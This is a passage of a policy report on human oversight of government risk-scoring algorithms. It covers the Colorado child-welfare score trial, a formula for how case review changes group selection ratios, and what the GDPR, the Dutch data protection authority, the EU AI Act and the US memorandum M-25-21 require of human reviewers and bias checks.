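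Children whose families had a score available later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, an average of about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 (a result on the edge of statistical significance). A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children. The county investigated about as many families as it did without the tool, so the improvement came from choosing different ones. Among the children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the team had seen a score. Among those they did investigate, they found injuries on about 11%, compared with 6% without the tool.

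Unexpectedly, the score seems to have corrected the reviewers' racial bias. When teams could not see the score, they investigated Black children nearly twice as often as others, even at the same level of predicted risk. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 60 percentage points. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. This fits the finding that stereotypes guide judgement when people have nothing else to compare a family with. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The estimate for all Black children, a drop of 13 points in the investigation rate, is imprecise.

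The reviewers may also have corrected the score. The law didn't allow the county to let the score decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had done so. Teams that could see the score did better, by this estimate, than the score alone would have on both child safety and equal treatment, particularly for Hispanic and low-income families.

The tool's developers lead the research programme that the trial belongs to, and their centre supplied the scores and did the random assignment. The main outcomes came from hospital records that the developers didn't have, which made those outcomes harder to influence.

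### What the child welfare teams had

Most importantly, the Colorado teams had information that the score lacked. The tool drew mainly on a family's past dealings with child protection and did not use the new allegation, because the text of the call never reached the state's servers. A child with no history could therefore get a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse. Staff had learned this from worked examples in training, so they knew when the score was likely to mislead them.

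The teams also had some time. Decisions took minutes, but about a quarter of the discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. Nearly all the benefit came from difficult cases, meaning those where the notes recorded uncertainty, the discussion ran long or the child had recently been in hospital. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The notes give some support to this, since teams with a score more often mentioned siblings, custody and how recent an event was.

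The teams had the authority to override the score, because nobody penalised them for ignoring it. They also saw every report that reached their meeting, so they could investigate a child whom the tool had rated as safe. The IRS's examiners and the Dutch childcare reviewers saw only the cases the system had picked, so they could take people off the list but couldn't add anyone to it.

Reviewers can have authority and expertise and still fail to correct bias. US judges also have information about a case that a risk score leaves out, and they are free to depart from the score. According to the research that Green reviews, they often override recommendations to release a defendant before trial, and they decide more harshly about Black defendants than about white ones with the same score. The child welfare teams differed from judges in several ways, and no study has isolated the one that mattered.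 Working in a group may have helped, because the Colorado tool improved equal treatment more when larger teams used it.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean case review, in which a person judges a particular prediction when the system makes it. He argues that these policies fail in two ways, and that the first failure leads to the second.

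Governments adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then require the same staff to check it because they worry about its mistakes. But judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. Most of the studies in one review suggest that people do it badly, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. London police officers, for example, judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

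Requiring human review can do harm if the review doesn't work. It can lead people to accept a system they would otherwise have refused, and the agency can blame the reviewer when the system causes an injustice. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but defended it from critics as only a "second opinion".

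The agencies in the tax and benefit cases made the same argument. Försäkringskassan's defence that a person always decides could be used for any profile, however good or bad.

The Colorado trial, a field experiment with professionals making real decisions, is the best reply to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. It found that people with a score did better than people without one and probably better than the score alone. Grimon and Mills doubt that online experiments, which supply part of Green's evidence, carry over to complex social policy. Green had called the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question and named some promising methods.

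It answers much less of the claim about legitimacy. Green points out that even a perfect overseer would not fix some problems, such as a system used for the wrong purpose or to watch people who shouldn't be watched. Better oversight would make such a system harder to challenge. The IRS's choice to pursue credit overclaims is an example, because an examiner who corrected every wrong flag would still work through a list built for that purpose.

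The two sides also largely agree about what to do. Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show by experiment that staff can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. The Colorado trial provides the kind of evidence he asks for, though it tested the tool in decisions that already affected real families. In the cases described so far, tax agencies have cited human review for years without producing similar evidence.

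### Explanations, training and feedback

In the studies that Green reviews, explaining an algorithm's predictions did not help people use them better. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong predictions more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. The Joint Research Centre's participants could see what each characteristic, including gender and nationality, had contributed to the score, but the generic model still influenced them.

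The Colorado teams, by contrast, got no explanation of why a score was high or low, but they knew which kinds of data went into it and what it predicted. Knowing what a score leaves out may be more useful to reviewers than knowing why one family scored 17, because only the first helps them see where to look for new information. No experiment described here compared the two directly.

According to the same review, training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In Colorado, the same staff handled families with and without scores, so the trial can't separate the effect of their training from that of the tool. In some experiments, people used advice better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. The Colorado teams heard the full allegation before looking at the score, but they didn't have to make a preliminary decision first.

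Feedback is the least tested of these remedies. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the model's, had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, but the experiment it summarises didn't test that. The experiment included a general warning that the advice could discriminate, which had no visible effect. However, such a warning is much vaguer than a table of someone's own decisions by group.

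### From a survey task to a quota

An official with a quota has to replace every case they drop. If the replacement is the next name on a list sorted by score, it comes from the same ranking and quite possibly from the same overrepresented group, so dropping a case spares one person without changing much about who gets checked. None of the survey experiments included this step, so participants could reject advice without having to replace a case. DUO's staff did work to a quota, and they widened the gap.

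Colorado comes closest to an agency with limited capacity, since it can visit only some of the families reported to it. Its teams kept the number of investigations roughly constant but changed which families they investigated. They could do this because they also saw the low-scoring families.

Survey tasks also have known correct answers. The Joint Research Centre knew how many sums each applicant had done, so it could calculate that following the models would have paid better. A tax official learns whether a selection was right only after the audit, and often not even then if the taxpayer never replies. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a related difficulty about hiring. EU courts judge discrimination largely by context, so there may be no agreed unbiased outcome to compare with the reviewer's decision and show that a computer misled them.

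These differences could make officials better or worse than survey participants at correcting a biased score. Officials know their field better, and their decisions affect real people, which may make them more careful. But they also have less to gain from dropping a case, and may fear blame if a person they released turns out to have cheated. The survey results are best read as showing what can go wrong even without those pressures. They can't be used to estimate how often tax officials would accept a bad score.

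### Correcting one case and seeing a pattern

Correcting a wrong score is a different task from detecting a disparity, and the studies' findings on the two differ. Allegheny's workers narrowed the gap that the score would have produced by deciding one report at a time, without needing to know the overall figures. The professionals in Italy and Germany knew that the advice they received might be biased against a group and passed on the bias anyway.

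Correcting single cases can only do so much, and a short formula gives the limit. As before, let s be the share of a group that the system selects and h the hit rate. Suppose reviewers find and drop a share c of the wrong selections and never drop a right one. Then

share of the group still selected = s × (1 − c × (1 − h))

If the hit rate is the same in both groups, careful review reduces both shares in proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change, as in the example of the invented agency. If the hit rate is lower in the group selected more often, review reduces the ratio somewhat. Suppose a system selects 12% of group A with a hit rate of 60%, and 4% of group B with a hit rate of 80%. If reviewers removed every wrong selection and kept every correct one, 7.2% of group A and 3.2% of group B would remain, and the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.25.

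| What reviewers do | Group A still selected | Group B still selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 4% | 3.0 |
| Drop half of the wrong selections in each group | 9.6% | 3.6% | 2.7 |
| Drop every wrong selection | 7.2% | 3.2% | 2.25 |
| Drop half of the wrong selections in group B only | 12% | 3.6% | 3.3 |

Even perfect reviewers would leave members of A more than twice as likely to be selected. The last row shows selective adherence, which makes the ratio worse even though every correction is right.

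Reviewers couldn't tell from their own files which row they were in. In Colorado, staff saw every report at their meetings, knew the families' histories and told the researchers they wanted greater equality. But the large gap among low-scoring Black children became visible only when the researchers sorted thousands of decisions by race and score.

Even with all the data, the count is easy to get wrong. Stapleton and colleagues had to redo their analysis after Allegheny County told them that the variable they had used to identify children contained errors and that they should define the population differently. Their count of children in the tool's first two years fell from 51,750 to 35,697. The racial gap remained. They had originally found that the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but the new analysis found the workers 2 points more accurate, and they withdrew any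 conclusion about which was more accurate.

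## What the law requires of a human reviewer

An agency is more likely to compare its audit selections across groups if the law tells it to. Legislators in Europe and officials in Washington have written rules on how people must oversee automated systems. Most of these rules call for a person who can overturn a result. Fewer call for a review of the model, and very few call for a comparison between groups.

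### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Courts read this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for laws that permit the decision and protect the person's interests. A tax or benefit agency can normally use only the last of these. The Dutch parliament has passed a general law of this kind, but it does not cover decisions based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, and it includes risk scoring.

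Agencies argue that Article 22 doesn't apply when an employee makes the final decision, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA said that it only provided information and that the lender decided. But a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case, and the judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

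Unlike that lender, Dutch and Swedish benefit staff did not confirm the suspicion in about a third of the cases their models picked. But the scores largely determined who was checked, and new Dutch applicants got no money until the check was over. The ruling concerned refused loans, so it leaves open whether "decision" in a benefit case means the final payment or the check.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

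In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised the state secretary for tax that a person must step in after the computer makes its choice and before that choice has consequences. The official must know how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. If in practice only the computer decides who gets a home visit, and the official doesn't know how the rule works, the law treats the decision as fully automated.

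The law's requirements also depend on which consequences count as significant. The authority thinks an ordinary check usually isn't significant, even if it takes up the taxpayer's time or makes an error more likely to be found. It is stricter about consequences that last, repeat or spread to other agencies. Its example is a taxpayer whose return the computer selects every year because it selected that person's return once before.

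On this reading, an agency can use automated risk selection without a specific law if it meets five conditions:

1. It has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
2. It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
3. The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement.
4. The selection has no other significant consequences automatically.
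5. The person can find out about the selection.

The authority didn't apply these conditions to the earlier scandals, but doing so gives an unexpected result. The reviewers of the Dutch childcare model didn't know why it had picked an application, so their work would probably not have counted as meaningful, even though they had full power over the file. Code 1043, which brought taxpayers' returns back for inspection for five more years, closely resembles the authority's example of a repeating consequence. DUO would probably have met the third condition, because its staff saw the scores and chose each student themselves, but they widened the gap between groups more than the profile did. The first two conditions would have caught that problem, and they rest mainly on the ban on discrimination rather than on Article 22.

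Many IRS audits might not meet the third condition if European law applied to them, because the IRS holds back the refund and sends the audit letter before anyone has read the return.

Fatma Çapkurt, a legal scholar, criticised the advice, and in April 2025 members of parliament asked the government whether agencies may profile people without specific legislation. Van Marum and Struycken (2025), the two junior ministers responsible, replied that July. The disagreement is largely about what "significant" means. If a fraud check is a routine inconvenience, the authority's conditions are a workable substitute for a special law. If being singled out as a risk is serious in itself, a person who reviews the file afterwards comes too late, and parliament has to approve the profiling first. This stricter view is more persuasive for benefits, where some parents waited months for money, than for a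 letter asking a taxpayer for one receipt.

### What the regulator found at the Dutch tax office

In March 2025 the authority asked the tax office how it selected returns. The answers showed more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) sets out the results:

| What the tax office reported | Share of the tools |
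|---|---|
| A person is involved | More than 75% |
| Staff based the criteria on general experience | 40% |
| Staff based the criteria on statistical analysis | Under 10% |
| Nobody recorded how staff arrived at the criteria | Almost 15% |
| The tool uses traits such as age, sex, marital status or nationality | More than 20% |
| Staff assessed the privacy risks as the GDPR prescribes | Under 10% |
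| Staff tested the tool for bias | A very small number |
| Staff assessed the impact on human rights | None |

Five years after it switched off its fraud blacklist, the office had people working with most of its tools but had tested hardly any of the tools for bias. Using a trait such as age isn't necessarily improper, since some deductions depend on it, but the office has to be able to justify doing so.

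The authority also told the office how to judge whether those people made a difference. They need all the relevant information, including circumstances that only the taxpayer can supply. They need enough training to understand, at least in outline, how the tool picks a return. They must be able and willing to go against the tool. Time pressure can reduce their part to a formality. Understanding the tool in outline is an easier standard to meet than the one in the 2024 advice, which referred to knowing a rule's precise workings.

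Two of its other requests concern the tool as a whole. It wanted the office to show that profiling finds more violations than random selection would. It also recommended comparing the people each tool picks with a random sample to see whether any group is over-represented. Only audits of the people in the sample would show whether a disparity was bias.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) is the regulator's reply to a plan the office sent in December 2025. An annex, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, calls the plan a solid basis but questions the office's definition of meaningful involvement. The office had mainly asked whether an employee could judge if a selection was justified. The regulator replied that the employee must also be competent to decide the outcome and able to change it. The office aims to finish testing its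 riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and will repair any faults after that.

### The AI Act's oversight duty

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) goes further than the GDPR on what a reviewer must be able to do, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

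- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 requires the agency that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness is a weak requirement, since the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no visible effect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's emphasis on providers, because automation bias depends partly on conditions the agency controls, such as workload. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to count whom the system selects.

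Other articles of the Act cover the review of the system itself. Article 10 requires providers to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 15 addresses the risk that a system that keeps learning from its own results will reinforce its own bias. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list.

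### Which systems are high-risk

That list, *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not if they profile people. An agency therefore couldn't avoid the rules by saying that its model only suggests whom to check.

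According to the European Union's *Recital 59 High-risk AI systems in law enforcement*, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. Recitals guide how courts read a law but aren't rules themselves. This one applies only to the law enforcement category, so it doesn't exempt a benefit system run by a tax office, like the Dutch one. But no other high-risk category clearly covers the selection of ordinary tax returns for audit, so the tools tax offices use for this would mostly fall outside the high-risk rules.

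A system must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The table shows how both tests apply to the cases, as if the systems were still running when the rules take effect.

| System | Learned from data? | Purpose | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare and rent benefit model | Yes | Benefits | Yes |
| Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's models | Yes | Welfare | Yes |
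| Swedish parental benefit profile | Yes | Benefits | Very probably |
| DUO's risk profile | Partly: people chose the criteria and used data to set the weights | Student grants | Doubtful |
| Dutch tax queries behind code 1043 | Apparently not | Tax | No |
| IRS Dependent Database | Partly: written rules, then a learned score | Tax credits | Outside the EU, and doubtful on the same test |

People did more to widen a gap in DUO's process than in any other in the table, yet it is among the processes the AI Act is least likely to cover. Its short formula may be too simple to count as AI, and the selection by hand certainly isn't AI. The GDPR and the ban on discrimination still apply.

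The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, including benefit systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The agencies had already withdrawn all the European models in the table, so the rules will affect only their successors.

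### The American memorandum

The US has no general law like the AI Act. The main rules for federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the label by adding a reviewer. The memorandum is clearer on this point than Article 22.

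For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions
- write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the possible effects on civil rights, have someone uninvolved in the development review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk
- keep monitoring for harm, including violations of civil rights law
- train the people who operate the system, and provide suitable human oversight
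- give people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public comment

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. The IRS was late, having agreed to finish its impact assessments only by November 2026.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risks or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, though the agency must still follow the rules where practicable. The IRS's two pilots for choosing returns to audit could qualify, depending on their size.

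It is unclear whether the rules cover the DDB. The memorandum presumes that systems for detecting fraudulent use of government services are high-impact, but a tax credit isn't obviously a government service. Like the AI Act, the memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It also covers only the part of a system that uses AI. It would therefore cover the learned model that ranks flagged returns, but might not cover the older written rules that flag those returns, including the rules that rely on incomplete birth records.

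The memorandum states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant wrongly selected for audit can't sue over a missing impact assessment. Under the GDPR, people can go to court and regulators can impose fines, as the Dutch authority did.

### Which rules require a comparison between groups

| Rule | A person for each case | Model review | Comparison between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for decisions with significant effects, unless an exception applies | Not in the article itself | No |
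| Dutch regulator's conditions | Yes, before any significant consequence | Yes, before and during use | Yes, in effect, through periodic checks for discrimination |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not necessarily, but overseers must be able to override any output | Not in the article itself | No |
| AI Act, other high-risk duties | No | Yes | Partly, through checks of the data for bias |
| M-25-21 | On appeal, where appropriate | Yes | Not explicitly |

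The current American memorandum, M-25-21, requires less than the 2024 version it replaced, M-24-10, which required agencies to look for significant disparities between demographic groups and to reduce any that amounted to unlawful discrimination. Under M-25-21, agencies must describe what their data contain about legally protected groups "when applicable". The IRS doesn't record race, so its assessment could be accurate without containing any information about race.

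### Limits on collecting and matching race data

Comparing people by race or ethnicity requires data that agencies often aren't allowed to hold. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as a substantial public interest laid down in law. Article 9 doesn't cover age, sex or nationality, so Amsterdam could compare applicants on all three. DUO had to turn to Statistics Netherlands for data on students' backgrounds.

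Article 10 of the AI Act, in its 2024 text, also lets providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if other data won't do, provided they restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. This helps little with ordinary tax selection, which isn't high-risk. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens promised advice on using such data in bias tests by the end of 2025, but its 2026 work plan still listed guidance on the subject as forthcoming. Until an agency knows what is allowed, the legally safest course is not to measure bias, and the Swedish audit office found that this kind of doubt held agencies back.

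In the United States, section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns confidential, so the IRS can't freely share them with outside researchers, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. The Census Bureau holds race data for most of the population, but a separate law forbids it to give other agencies information about identifiable people. The tax code does let the bureau receive some tax data for statistical work, so the bureau could match the two sets of records itself and release totals, much as Statistics Netherlands did.

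Asking for race on the tax return would be simpler, but the Privacy Act allows agencies to keep only information relevant and necessary to their legal purpose. Taxpayers might also suspect that the IRS would use the answer to choose whom to audit. Estimating race from names and addresses avoids both problems, because it needs only published statistics about groups. None of these laws prevents the IRS from doing what its research office began in 2023.

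### Secrecy

Agencies reasonably argue that publishing selection criteria would help people evade them. If people knew that a tax office checked every return claiming more than €3,000 in medical costs, a dishonest taxpayer could claim €2,950. In the US, section 6103 means that no law can force the IRS to disclose its standards for choosing audits if the Treasury secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. M-25-21 also lets agencies withhold code if releasing it would put their operations at risk.

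The case for disclosure starts from the right to a defence, because a parent who doesn't know why an agency picked them can't argue that the reason was discriminatory. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. The state had kept the risk model secret, partly so that people couldn't adapt to it. The judges found the legislation too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion on privacy was justified.

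According to the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an agency may withhold details of how it selected someone until it decides the case, if revealing them would seriously undermine the check. When it announces the decision, it must in principle tell the person why they were selected. Keeping the reason secret for longer requires a specific law, which parliament hadn't passed. The regulator also says that agencies can't use selection rules that nobody can properly examine, such as the weights in a neural network, because the people selected would have no way to show discrimination.

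These arguments concern different information. A precise threshold helps a cheat much more than a general description such as "medical costs that are high for the income". Results by group, which Försäkringskassan also kept secret, don't help a cheat at all. Random audits also make leaks less harmful, since someone who stays below every threshold can still be picked.

Publishing the criteria, as DUO did, isn't enough to expose bias. Where criteria must stay secret, an outside body can examine them in confidence. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company can show trade secrets to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. But what an outside body finds depends on what it investigates, and the Dutch authority's inquiry into the childcare model covered nationality but not income.
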